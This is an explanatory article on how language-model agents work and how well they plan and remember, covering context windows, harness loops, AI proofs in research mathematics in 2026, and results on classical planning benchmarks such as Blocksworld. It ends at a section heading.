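# Planning and long-term memory in AI models that excel at mathematics and science

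## How language models work and act as agents

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are all built on this ability, and their makers have turned them into assistants that answer questions, write software and work on research problems. By late 2026, such models had settled open problems in mathematics, some of them famous. People who use the same models for long, ordinary projects report more mixed results. The model sometimes loses an instruction from the week before, or drops a sensible plan halfway through and starts on something else.

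The complaints are about planning and long-term memory. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by working out where they lead, before or while carrying them out. Long-term memory is roughly whatever lets a model's earlier work affect its later work after it has stopped and restarted. The way a model runs has a lot to do with why a program that can prove a new theorem might have trouble with either, and whether it still does.

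### Tokens, weights and the context window

Models work on tokens, short pieces of text that software converts into whole numbers. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token averages about four characters in English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. In an example from Willison's *How coding agents work*, the phrase "the cat sat on the", with a space after it, becomes six numbers beginning 3086, 9059, 10139. The model uses those numbers to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and "mat" gets a high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, repeating these steps thousands of times for a long answer.

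A model's calculations depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Its knowledge of French grammar or the boiling point of ethanol is a side effect of learning to predict text, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains. The weights normally stay fixed after a company releases the model, so they don't change when users correct its mistakes, even if many users correct the same one.

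Anything else the model uses must be in its context window. This is the text, measured in tokens, that the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory and gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models, about three times the length of *Moby-Dick*. The question, the answer and any documents all count toward the limit. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot. The model keeps nothing after it completes an answer. Willison explains that a chat feels continuous only because the software around the model resends the entire conversation with each new message.

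Recent models also write intermediate text for themselves before they answer. With these reasoning tokens, a model can try an approach, find that it fails and try another. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, says that one response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. They take up space in the context window like any other text, and whether they stay there is a design choice. The guide shows reasoning tokens dropping out of a conversation after each step, though it advises developers to keep them during a series of connected actions. Anthropic's Opus models have kept them by default since version 4.5. If they drop out, a model can still see its earlier conclusion but not the reasoning that led to it.

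### Two stages of training

Training sets a model's weights in two main stages, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes as pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two shorter rounds of training on selected material. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

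A model trained only to predict the next token can learn to solve problems, as Bhatia (2026) demonstrates in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*. The puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles in a four-by-four frame with one gap, and the player slides them into order. Bhatia trained a small model only on a million strings of tokens, each giving a random board followed by the moves that solve it, so predicting the next token meant predicting the next move. The model solved 99.9 percent of random boards, none of which had appeared in its training. But it failed on a board one move from completion, assigning its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent. Random scrambling almost never produces a board that close to finished, so the training data included practically none. This was a tiny model that only imitated example solutions, and its failure doesn't measure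 what large models can do. It does show why the problems that are hard for a model need not be the ones that are hard for a person, since difficulty for the model depends on what its training contained.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts rather than on examples to imitate, using a score for each attempt to adjust its weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check. As *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the training software draws a question, the model writes several candidate solutions, and a checking program gives each one a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is not. The software then changes the weights to make solutions like the correct ones more likely and solutions like the incorrect ones less likely, and moves to another question. This process does not require worked solutions. The method's name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024),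 a training recipe that put this step last, after training on worked examples and on preferences between answers. Ettinger and colleagues keep the same order for the Olmo model that reasons before it answers. The method has become standard for mathematics and code, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) observes, because a program can check the results. For other tasks, developers often use a second model trained to predict human preferences, or a learned judge like the one *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) proposes.

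### One small repair, in three turns

After both stages, a model still only takes in a prompt, writes a response and stops. It can write "run this command", but other software, called the harness, has to run the command. The harness calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools (functions such as reading a file or running a program) and selects what text to carry forward from one call to the next. Some writers call the harness a scaffold, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves that word for the instructions and tool descriptions. A model and its harness together make an agent. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent takes an observation and returns an action. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* gives a plainer definition: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

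Suppose a shop has a short program that prices orders. Orders of 100 euros or more should get 10 percent off, and a test checks that an order of exactly 100 euros costs 90 euros after the discount. The test fails. The owner starts a coding agent in the program's folder and types "fix the failing test".

Those four words are too little to act on, because they leave out where the test is and how to run it. A harness therefore gathers facts about the project before the model does any work, as Raschka explains in *Components of A Coding Agent*. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) lists what goes into the opening prompt for OpenAI's coding agent Codex: general instructions, descriptions of the tools, rules about which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, at the end, the user's message. In the first turn, the model has all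 of this in its window but none of the shop's program. It writes some reasoning tokens and then a request, in a fixed format, for a command that prints the program and runs the test. The harness checks that the request names a real tool and stays within the permitted folder, then runs the command and collects the output.

For the second turn, the harness calls the model again with the old prompt, adding the model's request and the command's output at the end. The model now has the code, which gives the discount when the total is *greater than* 100, and the test report, which shows a price of 100 where 90 should be. This is enough to work out that the condition should be "100 or more". The model requests a change to that line, and the harness edits the file and records that the edit went through.

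That record is the only new text in the third turn. It shows that the file has changed but not that the program works, so the model requests another test run. The harness runs the test, which passes, and sends back the result. The model then outputs a sentence telling the owner what was wrong, with no tool request. The harness displays the sentence and stops.

In the loop that Bolin describes, work ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request, whether or not the program works. The loop would therefore have stopped even if the model had skipped the last test. The model itself decided to run that test before finishing, which was a very small piece of planning.

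In the example, the harness provided all of the model's memory. The model could use the test report in the second turn because the harness had put it into the prompt, and every later prompt contained the whole of the one before. Three turns add little text, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a single request, which Bolin notes can exhaust the context window. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter version so that work can continue. The model loses any detail that the shorter version omits unless the harness has stored the original elsewhere. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps a full log outside the window, because it is hard to know in advance which tokens later steps will need.

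If the owner comes back a week later with another fault, the agent starts again from the opening prompt. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, describes this as the central difficulty for long-running agents: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The usual remedy is external memory, meaning notes, files or databases that the model can write to and read from later. For example, the agent might have noted that the discount starts at exactly 100 euros. The note helps only if the model identified that fact as worth recording, and if either the harness puts the note into the new prompt or the model looks for it.

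### Several abilities under two names

The worry that language models can't plan is older than most of today's agents. Between 2022 and 2024, several studies gave models puzzles with simple, fully stated rules and concluded that the models could not plan. Most of those models answered without reasoning tokens, which Willison counts among the big advances of 2025. The worry about memory is that a deployed model's weights are fixed. A new employee knows the job far better after a year, but a model that does the same work for a year still has the weights it started with, so any improvement has to come from the text that its harness supplies.

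Neither observation covers everything people mean by "planning" and "memory". Planning, for example, includes several kinds of task. In a puzzle with known rules, a solver can search for the right order of moves before making any. In a software project of several weeks, the difficulty lies in holding to an aim across hundreds of steps and noticing when an early choice has gone bad. In an unfamiliar game, the player must discover the rules while playing. A company that launches a product may wait months for the result and never find out whether another choice would have done better. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others.

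Memory also involves several abilities, and a model may have some without the others. It may recall a theorem from its weights but miss a sentence half a million tokens back in its context window. It may find that sentence but fail to look up a note from last month. It may do all of this and still be no better at a job on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Such a model would lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after initial training, without the loss of earlier abilities.

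So the tests have to be separate, and good ones are hard to design. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and suggests borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. A test of an agent is also a test of its harness. United Nations University says that a strong model can do poorly on long tasks if it lacks structured memory and a way to recover from interruptions, and recommends evaluating the whole system.

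Results also go out of date quickly. Engineers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, which looks like a failure of planning. They changed the harness to restart the model with a fresh window. Claude Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early in the same harness, so the restarts were no longer needed.

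## What makes a task narrow, and whether research mathematics is one

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that work with the company's model Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) wondered how much else such a model could do. Its intelligence may not reach far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and the same model might struggle to plan a wedding. People usually shorten this idea to "mathematics is narrow," but "narrow" has at least four meanings, and research mathematics fits some of them better than others.

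### Four meanings of "narrow"

People call a task narrow for any of four reasons, often without noticing which one they mean. The task may belong to a single subject, as chess does. Its statement may be complete, so that no new requirements emerge partway through the work. It may have an answer that a person or a program can check. Or it may need nothing from earlier sessions, so that a solver with no memory of them is at no disadvantage.

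A very narrow system can be a very good planner. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is narrow in all four ways. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with a separately trained neural network for each game. Before each move, it builds a tree of possible continuations. The network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The program spends most of its search on the promising branches, then plays the move it has explored most. Yet the chess version can play only chess. The board and the rules are the whole problem, the result is clear when the game ends, and the program doesn't need to remember one game to play the next.

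AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures and probably the best-known AI result in the natural sciences, is about as narrow. It calculates a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It doesn't plan, because the task involves no series of actions. The sequence is nearly a complete statement of the problem, though some proteins change shape when they interact with other molecules. Laboratory measurements can check the answer, and each protein is a separate problem.

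A language model that proves a theorem differs from both because it isn't confined to one subject. OpenAI stressed that the model that settled the unit distance problem in May 2026 was a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system trained for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Theorem proving looks much more like chess on the other three counts.

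| Case | One subject | Complete statement | Checkable answer | Nothing needed from earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero playing chess | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the game ends | Yes |
| AlphaFold predicting a structure | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by experiment | Yes |
| A general language model proving a theorem | The task, yes; the model, no | Yes, once someone has posed the problem | Yes, by computer if the proof is in formal code | Usually |

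A good deal of a mathematician's job is choosing questions, inventing definitions and deciding which results matter. None of these tasks comes with a complete statement or an automatic check. In nearly all the famous AI results, the model was instead given a precise question to settle.

### What models had proved by December 2026

In 2025 the gains were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write and improve programs. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought that a specialist could have found any one of the improvements in a few months.

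By May 2026, the Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers was revising such estimates upward. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026), he reported that the model did original PhD-level research in about an hour, with almost no mathematical guidance. In June, the First Proof project reported its results from testing publicly available systems on ten research problems from working mathematicians. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of them. A harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which let the same model consult Claude, Gemini and others when it was stuck, solved six or seven.

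The scores are ranges because the graders couldn't always agree whether a proof's flaws were minor. Checking a proof in ordinary prose takes a lot of expert labor, and the graders spent two days together at Harvard. Many later results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

Larger results followed. In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its next major model, Astra, had solved ten well-known open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's rates. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean versions. In September, an internal OpenAI model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, settling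 one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumors about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial of them.

OpenAI followed in October with 722 manuscripts at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fell into 372 groups of results. The model therefore made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

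The Riemann hypothesis came next. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) control how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859, Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, and several independent checking programs accepted it. An attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

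On December 2, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, crediting an internal Claude model. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a rule that moves the space's points in a linear way, must carry some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checkers. Because a proof checker can't tell whether someone has formalized the wrong question, the audit also had to confirm that the Lean statement was about Hilbert spaces and not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which counterexamples have existed since the 1980s.

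Scores for the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, allow a rough comparison with other kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 96 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Both tests use complete, checkable questions that need no memory. On software, the model scored 74.1 percent on DeepSWE, 57.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 53.3 on the main part of FrontierCode. It scored 64.6 on Terminal-Bench Science, which is closer to a scientist's work at a computer.

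Percentages on different benchmarks aren't comparable, because whoever writes a benchmark decides how hard it is. Astra's scores therefore don't show that it is nearly twice as good at mathematics as at software. Comparing models on the same benchmark is more useful. Claude Opus 5 trailed Astra by 24 points on FrontierMath, but by only about five on Terminal-Bench and less than half a point on DeepSWE, and the two were level on FrontierCode. Whatever gave Astra its large lead in mathematics brought only a small one in software, which is some evidence that the two skills can improve separately.

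### Gowers and the counterexample theory

After OpenAI's ten results, Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, pointed out that the most famous problems solved by models had almost all been solved by finding counterexamples. A conjecture says that every object of some kind has a certain property, and the model finds one that lacks it. Gowers took seriously the theory that models are simply good at finding counterexamples, but soon found that it is hard to say what a counterexample is.

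Logical form doesn't settle it. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of three primes. (The statement usually concerns odd numbers, but that makes no difference here.) Gluskin proved in 1981 that in every dimension n there are two normed spaces, meaning spaces with a notion of length, that are about as unlike each other as two such spaces can be. With ∃ for "there is", ∀ for "for every" and d for the measure of unlikeness, the two results look like this:

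- Vinogradov: ∃N ∀n ≥ N ∃ primes p, q, r such that p + q + r = n
- Gluskin: ∃c > 0 ∀n ∃ n-dimensional spaces X, Y such that d(X, Y) ≥ cn

The two results follow the same pattern, yet any mathematician would call Vinogradov's a theorem and Gluskin's an example. Gowers attributes the difference to where the difficulty lies. Vinogradov had to find three primes that add up to exactly a given number. For Gluskin, getting the dimension right was trivial, and the hard part was finding two spaces far enough apart.

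Another problem with the theory is that if models had a special gift for existence questions, it ought to help them prove general theorems as well, because mathematicians constantly face such questions in those proofs. Someone trying a proof by induction may need to find a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one step to the next, and someone trying to show that property P implies property Q may look for a third property in between.

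So Gowers looked for a different explanation in how models search. They can draw on an enormous amount of mathematics and work fast, so they can get through many failed attempts. That suits some ways of finding an example, such as going through standard cases or picking an object at random and showing that it probably works. Other ways depend on judging whether an approach is getting anywhere. A mathematician may make a guess, work out why it fails and use that to make a better one, or try to prove the opposite and see where the proof gets stuck. Gowers calls this judgment a "nose" and suspected that models didn't quite have it yet. GPT-5.6 Pro often reported that it had reduced an open problem to a narrower question, which sounded promising at first but less so after five such reports without visible progress.

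The First Proof results fit this picture. Howlett reports that in one case a model succeeded with a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) sorts the results known by August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, which is close to what we would expect from Gowers's explanation.

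Events after August partly support the theory. The breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations and the new operator both resemble counterexamples, but the Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many zeros that turned out to be true. Gowers had noted that the strongest theorems proved by models were mostly not on the level of their strongest counterexamples. That no longer holds if one counts a proof found jointly with a mathematician.

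Gowers also said that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would change his mind about nose. That solution's method was unlike anything he had considered, and other mathematicians quickly took it up. Nobody could yet say whether the Riemann proof is of that kind, because it has 17 million lines and no readable account.

### How much planning a proof takes

The records of an earlier Claude run make it hard to believe that models succeed in mathematics by trying things until they get lucky, which might mean that mathematics needs no planning and that success there is no evidence of it. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

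The first session looks like trial and error in that Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. But 106 of them had some usable content, according to *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026), a commentary on the published materials. Claude kept a ledger of where each idea had got stuck, which smaller conclusions still held, and what it would take to revive the approach.

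Claude began the second session by reviewing the 106 entries in that ledger. It then divided new routes among about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model that each work on part of a task. Each route had a condition for abandoning it, and a subagent that abandoned its route reported which assumption had failed. One partial result from the first session seemed useless until, 12 hours later, it filled a gap in a new route. One subagent raised the bound to a half, another raised it to two thirds, and further work brought it to about 0.6725. Before Claude settled on the final argument, three subagents separately tried to find flaws in the draft, and one of them found a real error and proposed a repair.

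Setting subgoals, abandoning routes and choosing the next step based on how the last one failed all count as planning. The run doesn't show how much the planning mattered, since nobody repeated it without the ledger. Claude also had help from Sumner, who told it to try again after 650 failures and kept sending messages such as "keep going". Knowing when to persist is part of planning, so Sumner supplied some of it, although he needed no mathematics to do so.

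The mathematical advance was also smaller than it looks from the numbers. According to the same commentary, other researchers had already reached 67.25 percent under the extra assumption that all the zeros lie close to the line. Claude removed that assumption by combining their work with a paper from 2000.

The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence of planning by a model than OpenAI's less famous October results. In Alpöge's account, as summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), a mathematician guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The overall plan seems to have been largely Alpöge's. Most of OpenAI's results came from one prompt, so no person was there to redirect the model when a route failed.

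### Litt's list, and what a proof leaves out

In July 2025, after AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt urged caution. He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. In remarks that Willison (2025) reproduced, Litt listed the likely obstacles to autonomous research: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He added that some or all of them might be overcome soon.

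A proof appeared sixteen months later. Many others besides Litt had not expected it so early. Williams notes that Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that a panel of skilled forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10 percent.

The obstacles were real, and developers got around some of them without removing them. The August run produced 31 million tokens, far more than the one million that fit in the context window of Anthropic's current models, so the work was split among subagents that passed findings to each other. Consistency was still poor in June, when the First Proof entrants produced a great deal of garbage along with their correct answers. Developers responded by having models check other models, and later by having Lean check everything. Unclear rewards are hardly an obstacle when a theorem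 is precisely stated, and a later section explains how that affected training. Gowers thinks training data may still be a problem, because published proofs leave out the dead ends that their authors explored. Long-term planning improved, but over a day and a half of work rather than the months or years that Litt had in mind.

Planning is also easier in mathematics than in most other work. The axioms don't change while a model is thinking, and a lemma stays true once it is proved. A failed attempt only uses up tokens, so 650 failures do no harm. A formal proof either passes the checker or fails, and the model can find out which within the same session. The work also rarely needs a memory that lasts for weeks. The August run is a partial exception because it carried a ledger from one session to the next, but the whole effort took 54 hours.

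Williams's wedding differs on every point. The couple can't state everything they want at the start, because they don't know it yet. Guests cancel and a venue raises its price, so a plan made in March no longer works by May. Nobody learns whether the caterer was a good choice until the wedding day, when it is too late to choose another. The planner also has to remember in September that the bride's aunt mentioned a nut allergy in January. All of this is intellectually easier than work on the zeta function, and a model that proves theorems may turn out to do it well, but its proofs aren't evidence either way.

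## Planning when the rules are known

Researchers have mostly tested language models' planning in small worlds, such as a few blocks on a table, where the rules fit on a page and a program can check any plan. A real event such as a wedding makes a poor test because nobody can write down all its rules. Success in a small world is little evidence that a model could organise a wedding, but these tests isolate the ability to work out a sequence of actions that leads from a given start to a given goal. The early studies that found models unable to plan used worlds of this kind. By early 2026 the best model was slightly ahead of the best specialised planning software on one hard benchmark, though it still failed on about a third of the problems.

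### Three blocks and two goals

Blocksworld is the standard example. A hand moves lettered blocks, one at a time, between a table and the tops of other blocks. A state is the list of facts that are true at a given moment, such as "C is on A" or "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the hand can do it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Blocksworld has four actions. (A block is clear if nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it.)

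| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty |
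| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |

A classical planning problem consists of rules like these, an initial state and a goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write it as ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the initial state and G is the set of states that satisfy the goal. The function γ gives the result of an action, so γ(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. It has no value if the preconditions of a don't hold in s. A plan a₁, …, a_T is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal:

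s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) for t = 1, …, T, and s_T ∈ G

Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A program can then check any plan against the rules and report the first action that breaks them.

Even three blocks can cause trouble. Suppose C is on A, B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This puzzle, the Sussman anomaly, takes its name from the author of Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, an MIT thesis from the 1970s about HACKER, a problem-solving program that improved with practice. Six actions solve it:

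1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

The puzzle looks like two separate jobs, and many early planning programs finished one before starting the other. Suppose an agent does "A on B" first. It unstacks C, puts it on the table, picks up A and stacks it on B, which achieves half the goal in four actions. The hand can't then pick up B to put it on C, because A is on top of it, so the agent must take A off again, undoing the half it had finished. By the time it has put B on C and A back on B, it has used ten actions.

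Starting with "B on C" is no better. The agent can do that in two actions, but A is then under both C and B, which have to come off before A can move. The six-action plan starts on the other goal by clearing A, then puts B on C, and then finishes the other goal. To find this plan, an agent has to consider how each action affects the goals it isn't working on yet.

With three blocks, a program can simply try everything, since they can form only 13 arrangements. Ten blocks can form nearly 59 million.

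### GPT-4 and the disguised blocks

The case against language models as planners came largely from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, described in ordinary English, and the model solved 210. The researchers also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 found a valid plan.

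Changing the names hurt GPT-4's performance more. The researchers replaced "pick up" with "attack", "unstack" with "feast" and "on the table" with "planet", and stated the rules in the new vocabulary. The problem is unchanged for planning software, but GPT-4 solved only one of the 600, and none when the names were random strings. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised the totals to 26 with the misleading names and 12 with the random ones. *PlanBench* (2022), the group's benchmark paper, attributes such results to pattern matching, because reasoning should still work when the names change.

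GPT-4's plans for the ordinary blocks were also often wrong in basic ways. Valmeekam and colleagues checked the plans while ignoring all preconditions and any effects that make a fact false, which removes the difficulty of the Sussman anomaly. About 39 percent of the plans still missed the goal.

Valmeekam and colleagues offered an explanation for why so many people believed that models could plan. Making a plan requires knowing which actions exist and what they do, and putting them in an order where no action spoils another. A model trained on much of the web is good at supplying the knowledge, which is sometimes enough to impress people. They give the example of wedding plans, where readers accept any plausible list without running it through a checker.

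They also paired GPT-4 with VAL, a standard plan checker. VAL described the errors in GPT-4's failed plans, and GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times. Of 50 failures in each kind of problem, this fixed 41 in Blocksworld, 35 in Logistics, which involves delivering packages by truck and airplane, and only five in the disguised Blocksworld. The group generalized this design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The language model guesses candidate plans, translates them between formats and helps people fill in what a problem leaves unstated. External programs check the plans, so any guarantee of correctness comes from them. Mathematicians divide the work similarly when they check a model's proof with Lean.

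Then OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes reasoning tokens before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same group, reports that the model solved 97.8 percent of the 600 ordinary problems, 52.8 percent with the misleading names and 37.3 percent with random strings. For one version of the disguised test, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1 solved 41.6 percent of the problems, averaging 82 seconds per problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

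### 360 new problems

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems of each kind, to reduce the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, and the largest had 477.

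Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write a search program and run it. VAL checked every plan. The results now include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026.

The competing systems were three classical planners, each with 30 minutes and eight gibibytes of memory per problem. A classical planner searches through possible states, usually guided by a quick estimate of how far each one is from the goal. Some estimates assume that actions never make anything false. This assumption is crude but works well. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that one old estimate of this type had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true length of the shortest plan.

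Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, and GPT-5 solved 205. Of the classical planners, Scorpion Maidu did best with 234, while DecStar solved 227 and LAMA 204. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
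|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint a floor pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
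| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The lead of 11 problems is small, especially with one attempt per problem, and results varied widely between domains. Models did best where a solution repeats the same pattern of actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner. They did much worse in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34 problems to Gemini's 16, and in Sokoban, where a player can push a box but not pull it, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The next section covers SokoBench, which uses Sokoban to measure how errors grow over many moves. Length alone didn't stop the models, since GPT-5 produced one valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps. Using the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems, slightly more than Gemini, but this comparison favors the classical planners because the choice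 is made with hindsight.

The change since GPT-4 is clearest in the disguised problems. GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with ordinary names and none with random ones. GPT-5 kept about three quarters of its successes and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94 percent, using many more reasoning tokens. Names still matter more to models that don't reason at length. Debnath and colleagues gave an older model of that kind, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced the names in stages. The model solved 27 with the original names and 16 once every name was meaningless.

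Disguising a domain doesn't always prevent a model from recognising it. Gemini's reasoning tokens show that it regularly identified disguised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for instance by noticing that a puzzle about a grid and pushable objects must be Sokoban. It may then have used strategies from its training. Corrêa and colleagues never saw it identify the other four domains. If recognition explained the good results, the disguise should have lowered Gemini's score much more in those four. However, Gemini solved a net seven fewer problems in each group of four when the domains were disguised. Recognition therefore probably accounts for little of the score, although reasoning tokens needn't mention everything that influences an answer.

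The traces also show that Gemini often handled Blocksworld by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the towers from the bottom. On the Sussman anomaly, this happens to give the six-action plan without any search, because only C needs to be moved to the table and building from the bottom puts B on C before A is moved. On larger problems, the method still gives a valid plan but wastes moves by taking apart towers that were already correct. Finding a valid plan is therefore less impressive than it might seem in a domain with such a simple method. The models still had to carry out the method correctly, sometimes for hundreds of steps, while GPT-4 could not do so for 16 steps.

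### Cost and missing guarantees

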